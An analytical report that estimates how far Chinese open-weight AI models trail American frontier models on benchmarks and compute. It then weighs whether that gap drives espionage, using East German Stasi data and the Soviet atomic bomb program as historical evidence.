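An analyst can measure a gap in months by taking the follower's score on a test and counting the time since the leader first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. The first publicly available proprietary model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September.

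Even with one model and one index, the lag depends on the date of comparison. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and released the weights on 4 November, which gives Raschka's figure of 64 days. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. By then Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368 on the index. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so an average of release-day lags is shorter than an average over the whole period.

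Scores also rise in jumps from one release to the next. The first American model to pass a given score has often passed it by some margin, so a smooth curve drawn through the American releases would reach that score before the model's release date.

### Current estimates

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it found that since January the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 the group had estimated the lag at three months and 7 points.

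The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity as of October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It gives a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

The US government makes its own measurements through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) examined an open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. In its simplest form, with ability and difficulty on CAISI's scale, the method assumes that

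odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

If a model solves half the tasks of a certain difficulty, a model with 400 more points would solve about 91 percent of them, which means odds of 10 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. CAISI can use this method to compare models that did not all take the same tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

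Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged much further behind on private tests than on public ones. The writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American laboratories' lead at six to nine months in November 2026.

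| Source | Models that trail | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
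| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 9 public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 8 private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, and CAISI found the reverse. The two organizations tested different versions of GLM on different tasks a few months apart, so both could be right. Their disagreement is a reason not to give much weight to a difference of two or three months between any two rows.

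### Public and private tests

A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. The test questions may appear in the training data, or engineers may collect training problems that resemble them. CAISI therefore wrote PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

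| Test | Published? | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | Yes | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Yes | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting software tools (PortBench) | No | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

The mathematics scores are too close to 100 for the test to reveal a gap. PortBench is much harder, which probably accounts for some of the wider spread. Tuning to public tests may also account for some of it, as the LessWrong analysis of eight private benchmarks suggests. But the ranking of the two American models also changes, with Opus 4.8 beating GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public coding test and trailing it by 17 on PortBench. A high public score and a low private one therefore don't prove that a Chinese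 model was trained to the test.

Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without that prompt, scores on those tests were 5 to 10 percent lower.

Artificial Analysis publishes a second index, which tracks new releases and changes its tests from time to time. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on this index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53. Someone using this index in October could have concluded that Moonshot had overtaken three of the four best American models. Raschka preferred the other index because it puts models from different years on a common scale.

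Most published figures compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they measure the gap between China and the United States only roughly. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model by Raschka's count, was also behind the frontier, by 177 days on 3 December, about three months more than Kimi. A Chinese company may also have a better model that it keeps closed, in which case the open-weight lag overstates China's lag.

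### The same lag at a faster pace

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that it completes half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, mostly on software tasks. If a follower trails by a fixed number of months, the leader's time horizon exceeds the follower's by this factor:

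factor = 2^(lag / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Factor for a 3-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.8 |

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At the current pace of progress, a developer three months behind would be at about 15 hours, and one seven months behind would be at about 7 hours. At the old pace, the developer seven months behind would have been at 13.5 hours.

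A follower that stayed seven months behind while progress sped up would thus have gone from half the leader's time horizon to about a quarter. To stay at half, it would have had to cut its lag to 3.6 months. Epoch AI's general lag of four months corresponds to a 2.2-fold difference in time horizon at today's pace, slightly more than a seven-month lag did at the old pace. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap has narrowed in months, but the difference in what the models can do could still be unchanged or larger if progress in cyber skills has sped up in the same way.

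The example assumes that a lag measured on one index also holds for METR's tasks, which may not be true. Doubling the length of task a model can complete also does not make it twice as useful.

The lag in months is still the better figure for some purposes. For example, a bank may want to know how long it has before anyone can download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed one, and the ratio between the two countries' models is of little help with that. A trailing model may also be good enough to do damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

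### Unreleased models, reliability and price

Every figure so far compares models that outsiders can use. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI, for instance, cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, and these comparisons can't include a model that outsiders can't test. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models that are not public, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks. Unreleased models could bias the estimates in either direction, depending on how long each side holds them back, which is not known.

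Two models with equal scores may also differ in everyday work. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers closed models "more robust and generally useful than similarly scoring open models" (quoted by 4o4-ai). He gives no figures, but his judgement as an experienced user fits the results on private tests. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Lambert says closed laboratories may also pull ahead in one area by training directly on their users' feedback. A company whose model runs mostly on other people's computers gets much less of that feedback.

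Chinese developers have an advantage on price. 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴* (roughly, "Kimi K3.1 Pro costs 2.8 times less per task than Opus 5.5"), found that Kimi was slow and long-winded but cost $2.11 per task, which implies about $5.90 for Opus 5.5. A business that uses AI to sort invoices may care more about that saving than about three months of progress.

### Data centers and the number of users

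The two countries are much further apart in compute than in model scores. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, compares one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite photographs. The number and size of the cooling units on a roof show roughly how much heat the building can remove, and hence how much power its computers can draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the racks.

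Horinger has an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these equal about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for such comparisons, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. If the estimate for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has about 7 percent of its capacity, with a range of about 3 to 12 percent.

Electricity explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power currently drawn by the site's computing hardware at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the figure for Colossus 2 at about 946. Horinger therefore has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but 7 percent of its compute, so Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

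Other Chinese sites may already be larger than Horinger, or may soon be. Cottier and Bye name two that probably match or slightly exceed it. Tom's Hardware, citing a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed source, wrote that Z.ai had finished a one-gigawatt data center with only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. A gigawatt would be more than Colossus 2 draws now. But at Horinger's ratio of chips to power, filling the site would take about 660,000 chips, and Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Z.ai will probably fill it gradually, perhaps with newer chips.

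Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio of US to Chinese compute at about 9 to 1, and Wang puts it at about 7 to 1. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. That figure overstates the national gap because Chinese developers also use chips from Nvidia and from Chinese suppliers other than Huawei.

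Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, regards compute as the real American advantage, since at equal capability the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. The ratio could be even higher. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and each spent half a unit on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left for running models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

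These ratios limit what Chinese companies and agencies can run on Chinese chips, but not how many people use Chinese models, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help these models spread.

### Dividing the gap into causes

China trails by only a few months despite having a ninth of the compute. Lambert has called it surprising that the best closed models did not pull further ahead, given that difference. One explanation is that no single developer has a whole country's chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A Chinese company that concentrated its chips on one model could come closer to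 American developers than the national ratio suggests. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argued that export controls affect a country's whole AI ecosystem more than any one training run.

Several writers list causes of the gap without estimating how much each contributes. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told the House committee on China in April 2026 that Chinese laboratories lack compute because of both export controls and limited capital. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the lag could grow to nine months and listed chip controls, immature Chinese chips and the crackdown on distillation as causes. Anthropic, which has lobbied for chip controls,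 described a scenario for 2028 in which China catches up with or overtakes the United States "on the back of American compute".

Parrack estimates that if a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, its research is about 1.9 times as fast. The speed advantage is roughly the square root of the compute advantage because adding chips and AI researchers brings diminishing returns.

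A follower that learned nothing from the leader would complete only about 6.3 months of the leader's progress in a year and fall almost six months further behind. Over the seven months between Epoch AI's two general estimates, it would have fallen more than three months further behind, but the estimated lag grew by only one month. On these rough numbers, the followers stayed closer than their own research alone would have kept them.

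That remainder includes everything that passes from leader to follower, such as published papers, shared software, hired engineers, distillation and any stolen secrets, so it cannot be read as the share due to theft. It also includes the effect of any tuning to public tests and any error in Parrack's figure of 1.9, which he presents as a rough guess. If the true speed advantage were 1.2, the expected loss over seven months would be just over one month, and almost nothing would remain to explain.

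Better data would not fully separate the causes of the gap, because they depend on one another. Laboratories find good methods by running experiments, so some of the advantage in methods comes from an advantage in compute. Distilled answers can replace expensive training data and also some reinforcement learning, so the same million queries would count under data, methods and copying. Only experiments inside the companies could separate these effects.

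The timing of changes in the gap isn't clear evidence that copying narrowed it either. The LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has reported came in 2026. That year, Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag was slightly longer than in October 2025, while AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag was shorter. Distillation may still have helped Chinese developers a great deal, since the lag might have been longer without it.

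A small gap between American and Chinese developers does not prove espionage, because models from rival American companies also perform similarly. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53. A developer that is behind also benefits from knowing that its goal is possible. A wide gap would not rule out espionage either, because a developer with stolen methods but too few chips to use them would still be far behind.

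## Whether lagging behind drives espionage, and what past espionage gained

Lagging behind might give China's government a reason to steal, though the size of the gap can't prove that China stole anything. This argument assumes that a state that trails wants to catch up, that copying takes fewer resources than inventing, and that the state can use what it takes. China's leaders have said they want to catch up. The other two assumptions are harder to establish, and the best evidence on them comes from the Cold War. East Germany's spies probably raised its productivity, but by too little to close much of the gap with West Germany. Soviet spies may have brought the first Soviet atomic bomb forward by one to three years.

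### What China's leaders have asked for

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an AI development plan under which China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council admitted in the plan that China trailed in areas such as core algorithms and high-end chips. It called for more domestic research, as well as foreign acquisitions, overseas research centres and recruitment through talent programmes.

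Xi Jinping has tied this ambition to self-reliance. In 2018 he told an audience of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. He was arguing for Chinese research, though a suspicious reader may hear a hint of theft. At a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, he urged officials to recognise the gaps and redouble their efforts.

China's older science plan, for 2006 to 2020, has caused more suspicion. It promoted a sequence that officials summarise as introducing, digesting, absorbing and re-innovating foreign technology. According to a 2010 report for the US Chamber of Commerce, many foreign companies considered the plan a blueprint for theft. The sequence would describe a lawful licensing programme equally well, but it does show that Chinese planners have thought about absorptive capacity for twenty years.

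These documents show little more than that the leadership values parity. A public plan is unlikely to order espionage, so the absence of an order is weak evidence. A country can also have such ambitions without trailing, as the White House did when it called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". The pursuit of self-reliance could encourage or discourage theft. A government that expects foreigners to cut off supplies might steal methods while it still can, or it might decide that stolen methods would leave it dependent on further theft.

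### Whether spying rises and falls with the gap

If the gap drives espionage, spying should increase when the gap widens or when lawful supplies shrink. It should concentrate on the fields where the country is furthest behind and decline as the country approaches parity.

Known Chinese cases fit this pattern loosely at best. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022, five months before Washington imposed its broad controls on AI chips, and he did so for private gain. The distillation campaigns fit better. American agencies date them from late 2024, when Chinese developers were short of chips, and Anthropic's counts rose steeply in 2026, when the general lag was slightly longer than in late 2025. But Anthropic was also searching more actively by then, and the outputs of American models had become much more useful for training other models once they included written reasoning. The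 accused were companies, which would have wanted better training data regardless of the gap.

An earlier episode suggests that politics can change the amount of spying even when the gap stays much the same. The American security company FireEye reported in 2016 that break-ins by Chinese groups had declined since mid-2014. China had not caught up with American industry in that time, and FireEye attributed the decline to military reform in China, public exposure of the hackers and pressure from the US government. In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama had agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

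The longest statistical record comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) counts the scientific and technical items that informants in the West sent to the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi. The number fell from 10,756 in 1972 to 6,740 in 1979, while West Germany's lead in industrial productivity grew. It then more than doubled, to 15,658 in 1988, while the lead shrank. If falling further behind led East Germany to spy more, the opposite should have happened. But we would expect this pattern if the spying helped East Germany catch up, so the yearly totals cannot separate the motive for spying from its result. Western governments also tightened their trade embargo after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, which may explain part of the later increase, though the numbers had started to rise in 1980.

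The Stasi's choice of industries followed East Germany's industrial plans more closely than it followed the size of the productivity gap with West Germany. East Germany's leaders had decided in the 1970s to become a power in computing, and about two-thirds of the items that the economists could assign to an industry concerned computers and electronics. West Germany was roughly five times as productive in that field, which supports the gap as a motive. But East Germany also trailed badly in textiles and metalworking, and each of these attracted less than a quarter as many items as electronics. Energy and water supply, where West Germany did not always lead, came third on the list of targets.

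### Spying without a gap

Companies often copy their competitors, at home and abroad. Anthony Levandowski took files from Google to an American rival, and Meta has distilled Chinese models. If a Chinese laboratory did either, ordinary competition could explain it, even if China were not behind.

States that lead in a technology also gather intelligence on their rivals. Towards the end of the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, the head of the American atomic bomb project, sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far Germany had got with its own bomb. The Germans were well behind, but the Americans could not be sure of that without looking. The National Security Agency's intrusion into Huawei had a similar purpose. A leading state may want warning of a rival's progress more than the rival's methods, although the same files often contain both.

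Intelligence services may also gather whatever their sources can reach. Soviet agents obtained a British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb in 1941. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942 and made the bomb his highest priority only after Hiroshima, almost four years after the spies began delivering secrets.

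Several of those spies also chose to help. *Why spy?* (Wellerstein, 2015) attributes the physicist Klaus Fuchs's decision to ideology, and that of Ted Hall, a 19-year-old scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to a mix of ideology and ego. The Soviet Union had a use for such people because it was behind, but that does not explain why they came forward.

The gap therefore plausibly influences what a state collects, but it does not reliably predict whether a state collects at all. An analyst who sees China a few months behind in AI can reasonably think it more likely that Chinese agencies want training methods. The analyst should also expect some collection even if China had caught up, and some by the United States.

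### The Stasi's informants and customers

The records behind the East German study survived the end of the regime by luck. They list 189,725 items received between 1968 and 1989, with the date, source and keywords for each. Half of the Stasi's 2,968 informants supplied four items or fewer, and one man at the East German embassy in Washington, code-named FROEBEL, supplied 5,344. Most informants were engineers or other employees with science degrees, often in the middle ranks of a company.

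East Germany's state-owned companies could ask the Stasi to obtain specific technology. In November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann of the optics and electronics maker Carl Zeiss Jena applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The number on his application encoded the company and the year in which the Stasi was to fulfil it. Informants delivered chip-making technology in May and September 1988 and a sample chip in June of that year. Few records show so clearly who asked for a secret and who received it, and no comparable record about AI has become public.

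East Germany presented its own megabit chips to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, in September 1988. It never managed to mass-produce them.

### The effect on East German productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured productivity as total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. They calculated it for 16 industries in both countries and defined the gap as the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German. They then estimated how this gap changed over three years, given what the Stasi had received over the previous three:

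change in gap = ρ × (items ÷ output) + η × (patent gap) − θ × (starting gap) + industry and year effects

The patent gap is a proxy for the two countries' own research. Industry effects allow each industry its own long-run trend, and year effects account for changes that affected every industry at once. The economists' preferred estimate of ρ is −0.049, so one more item per million euros of East German output was associated with a West German lead about 5 percent smaller than it would otherwise have been.

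West German industry was 2.9 times as productive as East German industry in 1989. Without espionage, it would have been an estimated 3.1 times as productive. In electronics, West Germany's lead grew from 4.8 times in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989 despite the spying, and would have reached an estimated 6.6 times without it.

In the version that the American Economic Review published three years later, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage, more than twice the earlier effect. Applied to the same actual West German lead of 2.9, this implies a lead of about 3.3 without espionage. The basic relationship changed much less between the versions. An increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points in the working paper and by 7.3 in the final one,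 according to ITIF (2022), an American technology-policy think tank. The total effect evidently depends a good deal on how the yearly effects are added up over two decades.

A small share of the material produced most of the benefit. From 1980 the Stasi graded many incoming items, giving its top grade to only 2.8 percent of them. These had by far the largest effect per item. Items graded "average" or "valuable", about nine-tenths of the total, had no detectable effect. Items with low grades did have an effect, so the grades were an imperfect guide to usefulness.

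Espionage also paid off most where East Germany was already close behind:

| Starting gap with West Germany | Estimated effect of one more item per million euros of output |
|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | −0.388 |
| Second quarter | −0.128 |
| Third quarter | −0.065 |
| Largest quarter | −0.032, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, since engineers in the more advanced industries could presumably make better use of what they received. The top row is weak evidence about China, which is only months behind in AI. That row probably consists largely of food and tobacco, petroleum processing, and energy and water supply, the three industries in which West Germany did not always lead, and none of them resembles frontier AI. The decline over the other rows is better evidence, and it is much less steep.

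### How far to trust the estimate

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, so the correlation might not be causal. The estimate would be too high if the Stasi concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, and too low if it concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind. Innovation in a West German industry would also both create more secrets to steal and widen the gap with its East German counterpart, which would again make the estimate too low.

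The economists dealt with this in two ways. First, they predicted each industry's flow of information from informants already active in 1970, long before the Stasi could have known which industries would do well in the 1980s. This gave an effect of −0.066. Second, they used the moments when productive informants stopped reporting, often perhaps because they had retired or changed jobs, which gave an effect of −0.121. Both effects are larger than the main estimate, though the differences are not statistically significant. The second method would exaggerate the benefit if West German counterintelligence had caught more spies in the industries that were advancing fastest, but the economists found no evidence of this.

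A further check tested whether the information the Stasi gathered predicted productivity in 18 other countries that never received it. There was no significant link, except a weak one in the wrong direction for Luxembourg. Leaving out electronics lowered the main estimate only to −0.043.

The evidence still rests on 16 industries in a planned economy whose prices the researchers had to convert into euros. The result also depends on allowing three years for information to take effect. With yearly data the estimate falls to −0.031, and on the stricter of two significance tests it could easily be due to chance. This casts doubt on the precise size of the effect, but less on its direction, because stolen designs would take more than a year to reach a factory.

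### Whether the spying was worth its cost

Espionage was cheap for East Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate the gain at about 7.3 billion West German marks of output in 1988. According to its last head, the whole foreign intelligence service had an annual operating budget of 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The budget figures exclude what companies spent on turning documents into products, and probably officers' salaries, but the return would remain high even if the true cost were many times greater.

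Espionage also harmed East German research, and industries that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis has argued that the programme ultimately failed because secrecy clashed with the openness that science needs and money went into stealing technology instead of creating it. Glitz and Meyersson's data support her on the damage to research, but they consider the programme a success. Both judgements can be right over different periods. A company that stops doing its own research gradually loses the people who could understand the next stolen design, and when East Germany disappeared in 1990, its companies lost their informants as well.

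Other states have gained less. Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), because less advanced economies struggle to fit stolen technology into their industries. East Germany was one of the most industrialised countries in the communist bloc and shared a language with its main target, so its returns were probably unusually good.

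### How much time the atomic spies saved

The Soviet atomic bomb is the most often cited precedent for state theft of a decisive technology. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed on the theory behind the main American method of enriching uranium, and later a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. He also told Soviet scientists that plutonium tends to fission spontaneously, which they could not discover themselves because they had no samples. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American design.

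American officials soon tried to estimate how much time espionage had saved the Soviet Union. According to a news report headed *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet project by one to two years. The following April, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951) estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced it by at least 18 months. The committee reasoned partly by analogy that the American programme would have been about 18 months further on if the Americans had known early in the war what the Soviets learned by the end of 1945. This assumes that the Soviet Union could have used the information as effectively as the United States could.

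Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb programme draws on Soviet sources. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of his book, says that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. This suggests that espionage saved about one and a half to three years.

| Estimate | Time saved | Whose spying it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon Dean, 1950 | 1 to 2 years | Fuchs |
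| Joint Committee, 1951 | At least 18 months | Fuchs and three others |
| Holloway's account | About 1½ to 3 years | All atomic intelligence |

Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably quantify how much espionage helped the Soviet bomb project, because Soviet scientists repeated the work themselves. They had little choice, since Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of them about the spies. He steered them by suggesting promising ideas at meetings and earned a reputation for remarkable intuition. The Joint Committee assumed that intelligence would let the Soviets avoid costly false leads, but Holloway says they pursued every path, as the Americans had.

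The intelligence was useful because the Soviet Union already had strong physicists. A country without them might have achieved nothing with the same documents. In 1941, before the German invasion interrupted them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Kurchatov immediately recognised the British report as the work of very good physicists.

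A lack of materials slowed the Soviet bomb project more than a lack of ideas did. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. A search party found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this find alone saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them in mining, prospecting or construction. Wellerstein likewise considers producing the fissile material to be most of the work of building a bomb.

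### What documents leave out

Soviet engineers turned the bomb design they got from Fuchs into a working weapon by 1949. He also gave them the theory of enrichment early, but they produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. As a theoretical physicist, Fuchs could describe how uranium gas passes through a barrier, but making acres of barrier that did not leak or corrode took skills that he did not have and could not write down.

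Such skill is tacit knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons design depends on it so heavily that the world could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If the designers retired without training successors, later engineers would have to rediscover much of the craft, even with the documents.

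The two sociologists' evidence includes Los Alamos. They wrote in The Independent that physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

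An American experiment in the 1960s gives some support to the other side. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a credible design in about two and a half years. But they never had to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect tacit knowledge to matter most during construction.

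Personal experience doesn't guarantee speed either. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, so Britain had the knowledge and some of the people, but it still took nearly six years, from January 1947 to October 1952, to build and test a bomb. The Soviet Union, which spent far more, needed four years after Hiroshima.

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli extend the argument to conventional weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that the "advantage of backwardness" many scholars had attributed to rising powers, which can use the leader's research without paying for it, was greater a century ago. Imperial Germany could match HMS Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship of 1906, while China struggled to match American stealth fighters despite having far better access to foreign information.

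*Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) accepts that theft can help but argues that a country must first have the industrial and scientific base, and then go through expensive trial and error. The reason it gives is complexity. For illustration, a machine with 10 parts has 45 pairs of parts that might interfere, and a machine with 1,000 parts has almost 500,000. Engineers discover many of these conflicts only by testing, and a stolen drawing rarely shows which problem a detail was meant to solve.

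A critic, Professor Farley, objected that China was already second only to the United States in stealth. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) replied that stealth technology had spread remarkably slowly, even though its scientific principles date from the 19th century. China has since built its J-20 stealth fighter in large numbers. This evidence therefore supports a long delay better than a permanent barrier, and a delay of decades in aircraft is weak evidence about a delay of months in AI.

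### Whether AI methods are easier to absorb

Someone who steals the blueprints for a fighter jet still has to manufacture the aircraft, but a copy of training software is identical to the original and includes the results of all the debugging. A thief with the same chips may be able to run it the same day. Many valuable findings are also small. An engineer who learns that a setting should be 0.28 instead of 0.2 can change it without any new skill.

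Chinese laboratories clearly have the people to use such information. They have published a series of methods that other developers have adopted or studied closely:

| Method | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Group Relative Policy Optimization, 2024 | DeepSeek | Compares answers within a group, so that reinforcement learning needs no second model to estimate their value |
| Multi-head Latent Attention, 2024 | DeepSeek | Compresses what a model must keep in memory from a long text |
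| CISPO, 2025 | MiniMax | Limits the influence of unusual tokens in reinforcement learning without discarding them |
| Group Sequence Policy Optimization, 2025 | Alibaba | Adjusts whole answers at a time, which steadies the training of large models |
| MuonClip, 2025 | Moonshot AI | Prevents a fast but unstable training method from breaking down in very large models |

MuonClip is a good example of lawful absorption. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, the method it builds on, in late 2024 after testing it on small models. Moonshot's engineers found that Muon needed changes to work at scale, and then that some internal values could grow out of control. They added a limit on those values to make MuonClip, and used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in its error. Making the published method work on a large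 model took chips, experiments and judgement.

American researchers also learn from Chinese laboratories. The large reinforcement-learning study by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, included MiniMax's CISPO algorithm and its fix for numerical precision in the final recipe. Since MiniMax can develop methods that American researchers adopt, it can surely understand theirs.

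This record makes theft less necessary as an explanation for Chinese progress, because Chinese laboratories can evidently find good methods themselves. With that ability, a laboratory that obtained a secret could probably also use it, so the published papers are not a reason to dismiss the danger of theft.

One argument against easy copying is that managing the largest training runs takes practical experience. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on some 16,000 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta's engineers had to detect each fault, replace the failed part and restart without losing much work. Files can contain the software for this, but people learn from practice which warning signs matter. A team can get that practice on the largest runs only if it has the hardware for them. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048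 chips, about an eighth as many as Meta used.

Even a perfect copy of software can lose much of its value on different hardware. Software written for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Huawei's. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek had its own code and staff but lacked experience with Huawei's hardware. A thief with Google's code would be worse off, lacking both Google's chips and its engineers.

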